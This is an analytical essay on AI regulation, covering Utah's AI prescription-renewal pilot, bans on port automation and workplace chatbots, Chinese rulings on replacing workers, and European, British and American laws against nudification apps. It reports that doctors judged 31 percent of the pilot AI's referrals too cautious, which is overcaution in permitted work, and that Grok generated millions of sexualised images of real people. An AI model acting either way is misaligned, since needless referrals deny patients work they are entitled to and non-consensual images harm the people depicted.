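Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs what officials call a sandbox, in which companies can apply for temporary relief from rules that would block an AI product, in exchange for extra conditions and reporting. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives Doctronic 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Either side can end the agreement at any time. The state's licensing division promises not to penalise Doctronic for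 letting AI authorise prescription renewals, or its doctors merely for being the named prescribers. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic may not sell users' data or use it for advertising.

The system only renews drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule, and a doctor takes over if it finds one. Otherwise, the AI asks about the reason for the drug, its effects and side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. It sends approved renewals to the pharmacy and refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any stage. Pharmacists are told that AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a doctor. The fixed interview addresses one failure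 in the Oxford trial, because patients don't have to guess which details matter.

The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191. The state later removed one drug, which may explain the difference. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle calls the list "very conservative", but some of these drugs are not simple to renew. For example, the right dose of a blood thinner can depend on kidney function.

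Supervision loosens as the pilot goes on. A doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

### Results so far

In May, the state published Doctronic's first five months of results, which cover cases in which every decision still needed a doctor's approval. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a new lab result, before deciding on the others. A second doctor reviewed those other cases and thought the extra information was unnecessary in most of them, so at least one doctor supported 97 percent of the renewal recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered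 31 percent of these referrals too cautious.

Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. Doctors accepted about 65 of them immediately, and about two still lacked support after the second review. Of the 28 requests the AI referred to a doctor, about nine didn't need a doctor's decision. The 97 percent figure may be somewhat high, because the second doctor examined only the disagreements and might have objected to a few of the 65 accepted renewals. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

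An earlier company study of 500 urgent-care visits also relied on agreement with clinicians. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of visits, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2 percent. Doctronic's founders are among the study's authors. Neither set of results measures whether patients did better or worse, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in a report after about three months that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though an outside team that tried to trick the system had found potential vulnerabilities.

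A clean record at this stage is weak evidence that the AI would be safe without prior review. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, and each patient renewed one drug, a perfect reviewer would have the following chances of seeing at least one mistake.

| Renewals reviewed | Number | Chance of seeing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | 250 | 22 percent |
| Plus all of the next 1,000 | 1,250 | 71 percent |
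| Plus only a tenth of the next 1,000 | 350 | 30 percent |

The last row is there because Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. Unless the state has changed the terms, either the company or the article is wrong. This matters because the second phase is the pilot's best chance to find rare errors.

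The pilot has also been small. It was still in its first phase after seven months, so unless the state extended that phase, fewer than 250 patients had taken part. Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts" because people return to renew second and third drugs. That is a good sign of demand among those who try it, but the claim comes from an executive, and far fewer people have used the pilot than ask general chatbots about their medicines.

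### The doctors' objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was running. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and watch for side effects and interactions. The American College of Physicians made a similar point and objected to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) noted that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic can't.

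The state replied that a doctor was reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not start or change a treatment. This answered the concern only for the current phase. For the later phases, the disagreement is about what the AI should be compared with. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and if so, its interview is more thorough than ordinary practice. The medical organisations describe what a careful doctor would do. Both descriptions may be accurate, and the pilot can't show which is typical unless someone also measures how ordinary renewals turn out. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took the company's approach when it considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the pilot with the information that clinicians normally have when they renew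 a drug.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, raised two other problems, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The contract is unclear about how far Doctronic is liable for errors that injure patients, and vendors may change an AI tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, lists several changes to the pilot, including clearer liability terms and stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care. Mello now sits on the state's advisory group. The board's complaint seems to have improved the pilot without stopping it, which is easier when a company needs the state's permission.

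Federal officials have not intervened in Utah. The FDA declined to comment because it considered the matter outside its authority, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene, even though federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions. A future administration could decide to intervene, and Utah's agreement would not protect Doctronic because the state can waive only its own rules.

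Doctronic's agreement had ruled out new prescriptions, but in October Utah approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, also mentions physical therapy after childbirth. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*), and the state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Reviewing each one as closely as Doctronic's first 250 patients were reviewed would take many hours of doctors' time, and Utah is already short of doctors.

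## Automation of work: port contracts, employer bans and replacement rules

Employers want AI to lower their costs, but unions and courts restrict how they use it. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, for example, have won two successive contracts that ban fully automated machinery. Workers want AI to help with their own tasks, and employers who ban chatbots have a harder time controlling what their staff do.

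### What the port contract forbids and allows

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union for dockworkers from Maine to Texas, settled a contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) after a three-day strike in the fall of 2024. USMX represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The contract took effect in October 2024 and runs until September 2030.

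USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, defined as those "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, even though a person controls them.

Other new technology has to go through a procedure, so most of the contract is a form of channelling. Before buying equipment or software, an employer must write to the union describing its effects on safety and productivity, how many people will run it and what new work it will create. The employer and the local union then have 120 days to agree. If they don't, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the dispute remains unresolved, it must go to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The union can therefore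 delay a machine for about seven months plus the length of the hearing, but it cannot veto it permanently. Minor technology that doesn't change staffing or job functions can skip the procedure if both sides' chairmen agree.

The contract has special rules for yard cranes, which stack containers on land. Ports may add more of them and run them remotely, but a union operator must control the movement of cargo when a crane is serving ships or trucks. A terminal handling both at once must have at least one operator per crane. Local negotiators decide the staffing when a terminal is handling only ships. An appendix argues that human operators using cameras and anti-sway controls can match the precision of automation, even when containers are only two inches apart.

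Fortune (2025) reported that ports must hire new workers when they bring in modernising technology, but the contract's article on technology contains no general hiring quota. It sets a minimum crew for new yard cranes and requires the union and the employers to settle staffing for everything else. A port that replaced two old cranes and their operators with one new crane could meet the minimum and still employ fewer people. The two sides have also committed to developing a verifiable way to audit the jobs that technology creates, which suggests they do not have one yet.

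### Why the port ban holds

The union has few places to watch. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, covers the ten largest American container ports, five of which are on the East and Gulf coasts. Each port has two to seven container terminals, so those five have between 10 and 35 in total. Union members work in the terminals every day and would notice a crane with nobody at the controls. Scheduling software is harder to see, so the union depends more on employers' written notices and on audits to detect it.

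The union can demand an independent audit of any technology that has gone through the procedure. If the auditor finds a violation, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day to the local container royalty fund, which pays wage supplements to dockworkers, so the workers who complain share in the penalty. The contract doesn't specify whether the penalty starts on the day the machine began operating or the day the auditor reported.

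That penalty comes to $3.65 million a year. The top hourly wage for dockworkers was $39 before the contract and will reach $63 in October 2029. At 2,000 hours a year, one worker on the top rate will then cost $126,000 in basic pay. A terminal would have to eliminate about 29 such jobs to cover the penalty, or about 15 if overtime and benefits doubled the cost of each job.

A strike would cost more, and although the contract has a no-strike clause, the union can withhold labour from a terminal that violates the technology rules and refuses to acknowledge the violation. It can also refuse to unload the ships of any carrier that has not signed the contract. A shipping line that left the contract to use a new automated terminal would risk having nobody to unload its ships at other East Coast ports. The union is a chokepoint for dock labour because every carrier needs it and none can easily replace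 it.

Employers also seem less eager to automate fully than the dispute suggests. A few American ports and terminal operators told GAO that recovering the cost of automated cargo-handling equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment would be wearing out. One person in the industry estimated that a terminal must handle at least 2.5 to 3 million 20-foot container units a year to earn a return, and most American ports handle less than that. Two operators reported that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machinery after several years. One terminal, however, reported no injuries in the months after it installed automated cranes, down from two or three a month. GAO found too few studies and too little data to draw general conclusions about how automation affects ports.

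The slow payback makes defiance even less attractive. An employer who installed forbidden cranes would need many years of uninterrupted work to recover the money, and the union could stop work at any point in that time. A drug dealer or software reseller, by contrast, can recover the cost of evasion within days.

The previous contract, from 2018, also banned equipment "devoid of human interaction", according to FreightWaves' *ILA*. The ban will therefore be about 12 years old when the current contract ends, which is too short a time to refute the claim that full automation is inevitable. The current contract also increases the incentive to automate, because it raised the top wage by 61 percent.

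### Whether cargo goes elsewhere

Shippers can respond to a restriction at one port by moving cargo to another, which would be displacement. According to CBS News, the only three fully automated terminals in the United States are in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where dockworkers belong to a different union. In 2024 those two ports had the strongest growth among the large North American ports in a report by the property firm Savills (GlobeSt, 2025). Savills attributes this to shippers moving cargo away from the East and Gulf coasts before the strike.

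AJOT's *Is the 'Cargo Pendulum' swinging back to West Coast Ports?* reports, citing a West Coast shipping association, that the coast's share of imported goods had risen to 43.4 percent by August 2024. The ban on automation at East Coast ports may not have caused this rise, because cargo has also moved the other way. IHS Markit reports that the West Coast's share of container imports from Asia fell from 62 percent in the first half of 2021 to 57 percent in the first half of 2023. West Coast dockworkers were then in a long contract dispute, and shippers sent cargo east, to the ports that had the ban.

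Shippers in both cases seem to have been avoiding the risk of a strike. In January 2025 the Journal of Commerce (2025) predicted that the diverted cargo would return once the ILA settled. Some cargo may still move gradually to automated terminals if they become much cheaper to run, and strike-related changes of a few percentage points would hide the start of that shift.

### Samsung's ban on chatbots

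Employers face the opposite problem when they try to stop staff from using AI, because a chatbot takes up no space and anyone with a phone can use one. Samsung restricted chatbots in spring 2023 after employees gave ChatGPT confidential material. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, reports that one employee pasted in secret source code while trying to fix a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get the minutes written. Staff who broke the security rules risked dismissal. Other large companies also restricted chatbots in early 2023, and Amazon warned its employees that January not to give chatbots confidential information.

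Samsung's ban was partial from the beginning. According to KED Global, it applied to the division that makes phones and home appliances. Staff there could not use ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot at the workplace on any device, but could use them outside work if they did not enter company information. The chip division did not ban the tools entirely. Samsung could monitor its own computers, but it relied on employees' honesty to enforce the rule outside work.

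Samsung called the ban temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents. In June 2026, after a pilot with about 2,500 people, the division that had imposed the ban gave its employees a choice of ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude, as Kim (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes a wider rollout, to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and everyone in the device division worldwide. OpenAI sells to Samsung and buys memory chips from it, so its enthusiasm about the deal carries little weight.

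AI News notes that the rollout came three years after the restriction. Staff demand was probably not the only reason for the change, since Samsung's managers also wanted higher productivity. The product had changed too. Days before the 2023 ban, OpenAI said it would not train on business subscribers' conversations by default. The version Samsung eventually bought also lets a company control access and data protection, which addressed much of Samsung's concern about losing control of its secrets. Neither company has published how many employees secretly used chatbots in the meantime, so the leak share is unknown. One company's reversal also can't show how most such bans ended.

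### How many workers use unapproved AI

Surveys suggest that shadow AI is common. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers 47 countries. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, the study included more than 32,000 workers, of whom 58 percent intentionally used AI at work and a third did so weekly or daily. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, reports more of the study's results. Among employees who used AI, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer, so at least 12 percent used both. Some 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing their use of it.

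Companies with something to sell produced or helped to produce much of this evidence.

| Survey | Main findings | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 58 percent of employees use AI at work; 44 percent admit breaking policy | KPMG sells advice on adopting and governing AI |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 75 percent of knowledge workers use generative AI; 78 percent of AI users bring their own tools | Microsoft sells AI tools for offices and owns LinkedIn |
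| IBM, 2025 | One organisation in five had a data breach due to shadow AI; those with a lot of it paid $670,000 more per breach | IBM sells security and AI-governance software |

A seller of approved tools benefits if managers believe that their staff are already using unapproved ones. The Melbourne study is the most reassuring of the three because university researchers led it. Its findings on secrecy are close to those of the Microsoft survey, in which 52 percent of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. IBM's $670,000 is a cost difference between two groups of organisations. Those with a lot of shadow AI may also have had weaker security overall, so removing the AI might not save that money.

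None of these surveys measures a leak share. A worker who uses a personal chatbot account at a company with no AI policy isn't evading a restriction, and IBM found that only 37 percent of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. A worker can also break a policy while using an approved tool, for example by entering a customer's details. Measuring the leak share would require counting AI users at companies before and after a ban.

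Interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) help explain why people evade total bans. Eight of them worked for companies that disallowed generative AI, and some admitted using it secretly. Three participants used it on personal laptops rather than company devices. AI can save screen reader users much of the effort of moving between windows and messages, so those who obey a ban may fall behind sighted colleagues. One participant, who sometimes manages other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to their use of AI and expected to continue. If managers privately think a ban is unreasonable, it will catch few people, however good the monitoring software is.

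These interviews are too few to show how common such evasion is. But they do show a harm that a company-wide ban can hide, because the workers who gain most from the tool may have the strongest reason to break the rule and the most to lose if caught.

Data from Denmark suggest that employers still have considerable influence over chatbot use. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to employment records. The workers were in 11 occupations whose tasks chatbots can help with. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and many provided their own chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that these investments increased adoption, narrowed the gaps between demographic groups and made the tools more useful at work.

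Encouragement from Danish employers increased chatbot adoption, which suggests that some workers wait for permission or for a tool suited to their job. If everyone who wanted a chatbot had already been using a free one secretly, encouragement would have made little difference. A ban would probably keep the waiting workers away from AI, so the leak share of employer bans is likely well below 100 percent. But the Danish employers were mostly encouraging AI rather than banning it, and a worker who never bothered to try a chatbot may be easier to influence than one who depends on it.

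The same records suggest that each worker has little money at stake. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), the newer version of the study, finds that workers report productivity benefits but that chatbots have had almost no effect on earnings or recorded hours. A worker who breaks a ban probably gets an easier day or does better work, but seldom earns more. That is enough to tempt people when the tool is free and they are unlikely to be caught.

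### A ban with a comparison group

Volunteers at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer communities, imposed a ban whose effects researchers could measure. Each community covers one subject, and people can mark an answer to their question as accepted. By April 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, 18 of the communities had banned AI-generated answers. Moderators used detection software and their own judgement to find these answers, deleted them and sometimes suspended the accounts that posted them.

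In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) matched these communities with similar ones that had no ban and applied the difference-in-differences method of the Italian programmer studies to weekly figures. After the ban, questions rose by an average of 13 percent. The average number of answers per question did not change, so volunteers wrote roughly 13 percent more answers in total. But the share of questions that received an accepted answer within the standard time fell by 3.3 percent.

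The communities could have solved more problems even though that share fell. Suppose a community received 100 questions a week before the ban and solved 40 on time, then received 113 a week after it. If the share fell by 3.3 percent of its earlier value, to 38.7 percent, the community would solve about 44 on time. If the share fell by 3.3 percentage points, the community would still solve about 41. With a fall of 3.3 percentage points, the total would drop only in communities that had been solving fewer than about 29 percent of questions on time.

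The effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Questions increased where AI was less reliable and people valued human contact. Timely answers became rarer where AI was good at the subject and human contact mattered less. After the ban, both askers and answerers wrote longer and more personal posts, which may be one reason answers took longer. Ma and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Wang and Zheng, which found that a ban reduced both questions and answers in mostly programming-related communities.

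People could still ask a chatbot after the ban, and those who came to Stack Exchange were more likely to want a human answer. The ban therefore separated AI answers from human ones more than it suppressed AI use, so visitors had little reason to evade it. Volunteers had more reason, since a chatbot can produce answers quickly and good answers earn reputation points on the site.

The communities chose their bans, so they may have differed from the others in ways that matching missed, although the researchers found no sign that the two groups had been diverging before the bans. The results also come from a time when chatbots were much less reliable. If the benefit of a ban depends on human answers being better, that benefit has probably shrunk in many subjects since 2023, though the social reason for preferring a person may last longer.

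### Rules on replacing workers

Some rules let employers use AI but limit how they may treat the workers it replaces. Chinese courts and arbitrators have applied general employment law in this way. In a case that a Hangzhou court publicised in April 2026, a technology company automated an employee's job, offered a lower position, and dismissed the employee for refusing it. The court found the dismissal illegal, according to Fortune (2026), because the company had not shown that it was downsizing or in difficulty, or that continuing the contract had become impossible. The court said separately that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss workers or cut their pay because of technological progress.

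Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that the company had tried to reassign the worker at drastically lower pay. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) puts the compensation at more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000. A worker in Beijing who collected map data won a similar case in 2025. According to NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the arbitration panel decided that switching to AI was the employer's own business choice and that the employer had shifted the cost onto the worker.

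These decisions in effect put a price on replacing workers. Suppose a company pays a worker 20,000 yuan a month, and AI can do the job for 5,000. If the company dismisses the worker illegally and pays 260,000 yuan in compensation, it recovers that money in a little over 17 months. A company that expects to use the AI for longer would still gain, although the compensation would take some of the saving. None of these decisions prevents a company from waiting for employees to leave and not hiring replacements. That would hurt the people who would have got those jobs later, and they have no contract to enforce.

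Under the Hangzhou reasoning, employers could also justify a dismissal by showing real business difficulties. NPR notes that a slow economy and rising costs are squeezing corporate profits, so more companies may be able to do this. Chinese court decisions also do not generally bind other courts. For now, the rulings make it more expensive to replace workers suddenly, but they do not slow the adoption of AI, which the Chinese state is promoting.

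Hollywood's unions bargained for limits on replacement by AI during their strikes in 2023. The Writers Guild of America's contract with the studios that year restricted AI without banning it. AI-generated text did not count as literary material, so a studio could not use a machine's draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios had to tell writers when material they handed over came from AI, and could not require them to use AI. Writers could use it themselves if the studio agreed. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules that required studios to get a performer's consent and pay them for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio that wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Both contracts were due to expire in mid-2026.

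The writers' terms reduce what a studio gains by replacing people, since generating a first draft saves little if the writer's fee stays the same. The duty to disclose is harder to enforce, because a writer who receives an outline may have no way of knowing that a machine produced it. Actors are in a stronger position, because a replica on screen is public and the actor will probably recognise it.

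### Detection, number of sites and the gain from cheating

An employer or worker has a reason to break a rule when

G > p × L

where G is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance of being caught and L is the loss that follows. Suppose a chatbot saves an office worker half an hour a day, which the worker values at $20, and that losing the job would cost the worker $20,000. Breaking the ban is worthwhile if the chance of being caught on any given day is below 0.1 percent, or about once in four years of work. An employer that logs traffic on company computers can easily do better than that. On a personal phone, the chance is close to zero unless a colleague complains.

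A port terminal that installed forbidden cranes would be nearly certain to be caught, so its decision would depend almost entirely on whether the savings exceeded the penalty and the cost of a strike. Raising the penalty would therefore work against terminals, but it would do little against shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. Workers who do this are unlikely to be caught, and a company that enforced a harsh penalty might have to dismiss many of its best workers.

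| Restriction | What a violation looks like | Who has a reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Port contract | A crane with nobody at the controls | Dockworkers, who would lose work |
| Employer's ban on chatbots | A question typed on a private phone | Almost nobody |
| Stack Exchange's ban | A public post that reads like a chatbot's | Moderators and rival contributors |
| Chinese rulings on dismissal | A lost job | The dismissed worker |

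China has far too many employers for inspectors to watch, but each illegal dismissal gives someone a reason to go to arbitration, and these complaints can make up for the lack of inspection. Shadow AI creates no such complainant, because the worker gets help, the manager gets the work sooner, and the company may learn of the harm only if its data turn up somewhere else. An employer can reduce G more easily than it can raise p. It can provide an approved tool good enough that the unapproved one is no longer worth the risk, as Samsung chose to do in 2026.

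## The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union's ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026. These apps turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic nude or sexual image. They harm the person in the photograph, who usually hasn't agreed to the image and may not know it exists. By contrast, a worker who secretly uses a chatbot, or a teenager who lies about their age to keep an AI companion, mainly risks harm to themselves or their employer.

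Many of the victims are children. Six percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 told the child-protection group Thorn that someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children across 11 countries, which must be extrapolated from a sample. Both figures may include images made with tools other than nudification apps.

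In Becker and colleagues' model of bans, enforcement at a demand elasticity of −0.5 is worthwhile only if a use does more than twice as much harm as it is worth to the user. A nudified image may be worth a few dollars to the customer, but it harms the person depicted, and hardly anyone would accept a few dollars to appear in one. Some people would give the customer's enjoyment no weight because it comes from violating someone else. Whether or not that enjoyment counts, strong demand makes the ban harder to enforce but does little to weaken the case for it.

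### Demand before the ban

*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, counted 181 websites that let users upload photographs of real people and get nude versions back. Together the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them on one site. The total probably counts some people more than once, and many visitors never make an image. On April 1, 2026, 163 of the sites seemed to be accessible from the United Kingdom, and only two checked that users were adults.

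Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tracks a smaller group of sites. According to its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. The largest site ISD tracked had nearly as many visitors as those ten sites had visits. Either the market grew very quickly over the winter or the two organisations measured traffic differently, so the two figures can't be used together to show a trend.

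Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 review of 85 sites, estimated their combined revenue at up to $36 million a year. Many sell credits that customers spend on images. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes how such services also pay partners a share of revenue for sending them customers. One service claimed that its partners had earned $2.6 million, a figure Graphika could not verify.

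Other people make such images with downloadable models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, explains that early tools required considerable technical skill, which limited them to a small group, and that newer image models made that barrier very low. In 2025 Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to imitate specific real people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 percent of the models imitated women. These totals don't show how many downloads led to a sexual image.

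Demand also rose sharply when a mainstream company made the images easy to get. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in posted photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including images of people in swimwear and underwear. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Most people who made images with Grok had probably never looked for a dedicated site, which suggests that much of the demand depends on convenience.

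### What the European law forbids

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two practices to that list. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

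A supplier breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material, as a dedicated nudification app is. A supplier also breaks it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it, as with a general image generator that has weak filters. Relabelling the product as a photo editor doesn't help the supplier, whereas in Illinois a chatbot's supplier can largely avoid the therapy ban by not calling it a therapist.

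Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act binds suppliers outside the EU if they offer a system there, and the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II* includes suppliers who charge nothing. The new rule also forbids "deployers" to use a system for nudification, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The ban therefore doesn't cover a teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home, and only national criminal law can apply to them. Similarly, during American Prohibition, the Volstead Act targeted making and selling alcohol, not drinking it.

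The ban has a small exception for consensual images. A supplier may offer a tool for making intimate images if its distribution makes it possible to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A ticked box on an anonymous website would hardly prove consent. Cartoons, medical uses and virtual clothing try-ons that expose nothing also remain legal. EU lawmakers relied on these limits to argue that the ban is a proportionate restriction on free expression.

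Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For small and medium-sized firms, however, the AI Act applies whichever is lower. If Indicator's 85 sites shared $36 million equally, each would take in about $424,000 a year and face a maximum fine of about $30,000. The fines are therefore a much greater threat to large companies such as X than to a typical nudification site. An order to withdraw the product would hurt a small operator more than a fine, provided the authorities could find the operator.

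### How the ban entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the law on November 19, 2025, as a package of changes to simplify the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Two months after the Grok episode, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announced amendments that would add the ban. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the ban to the global outrage over Grok's images.

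Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on May 7, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports that Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called the result "an outright ban" and stressed that the apps harm real people, overwhelmingly women. The Council approved the text on June 29, IRIS Legal Observations reports, and it entered into force on July 27, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Suppliers then had just over four months to comply. The same package delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

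### British and American rules

The United Kingdom also punishes individuals. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The solicitor Helen Holder notes that the Grok images also led Ofcom, the communications regulator, to open a formal investigation.

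The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) added an offence of making or supplying a tool for such images, punishable by up to three years in prison. It came into force on June 29. The court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. Directors and managers who consented to a company's offence are also guilty. Internet companies that only store a tool for a customer are not liable unless they learn what it is and fail to remove it promptly. The police can therefore put pressure on a hosting company by telling it what it is hosting. The Home Office published detailed guidance for officers, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

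The same Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and executives who ignore a removal order from Ofcom risk prison, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent, and also gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. It covers publication but not the tools that make the images, so action against the tools has come mainly from state and city lawyers.

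| | EU AI Act | United Kingdom | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the tool | Banned since December 2, 2026 | A crime since June 29, 2026 | Not covered |
| Making an image privately | Not covered | A crime since February 6, 2026 | Not covered |
| Removing published images | No deadline | 48 hours | 48 hours |

### What earlier interventions did

In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfake videos, closed permanently because a critical service provider had withdrawn its service, according to a notice on the site. Han and colleagues had earlier counted about 43,000 videos there, with 1.5 billion views. One company's decision thus closed a site that had survived years of public criticism. It is unclear where its visitors went. The ten generator sites tracked by Indicator were about as busy in October as in the spring, which is some evidence against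 a mass migration to them, but they sell a different service.

Also in May 2025, the main site for sharing image models banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to another large platform. That is about one in seven of the 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, most of them on the first site. This is a rough measure because the two counts used different methods, users may have saved the most popular models first, and copies already on home computers keep working.

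App stores have acted when outsiders named specific apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 apps in Apple's store that could undress people in photographs, and Apple said it had removed 28. The number of removals is weak evidence about use, because many of the apps were general photo and video editors and customers may have kept apps they had already installed.

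Advertising bans have been less effective. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on ads for these tools, but Indicator found 9,156 such ads on Facebook and Instagram between September 10 and its report late that year. *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* puts the total for 2025 above 25,000. Some ads led to services, apparently run by scammers, that delivered no image. If such scams become common, buyers will have less reason to trust other sites, as often happens in illegal markets.

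San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024 and had sued those behind 22 nudifiers by February 2026. His office reported in mid-2025 that ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. When it first sued, the office said the 16 sites had received 200 million visits in six months, or about 33 million a month. Indicator's total of 10 million for ten sites is far lower, but the lists of sites differ and the methods probably do too.

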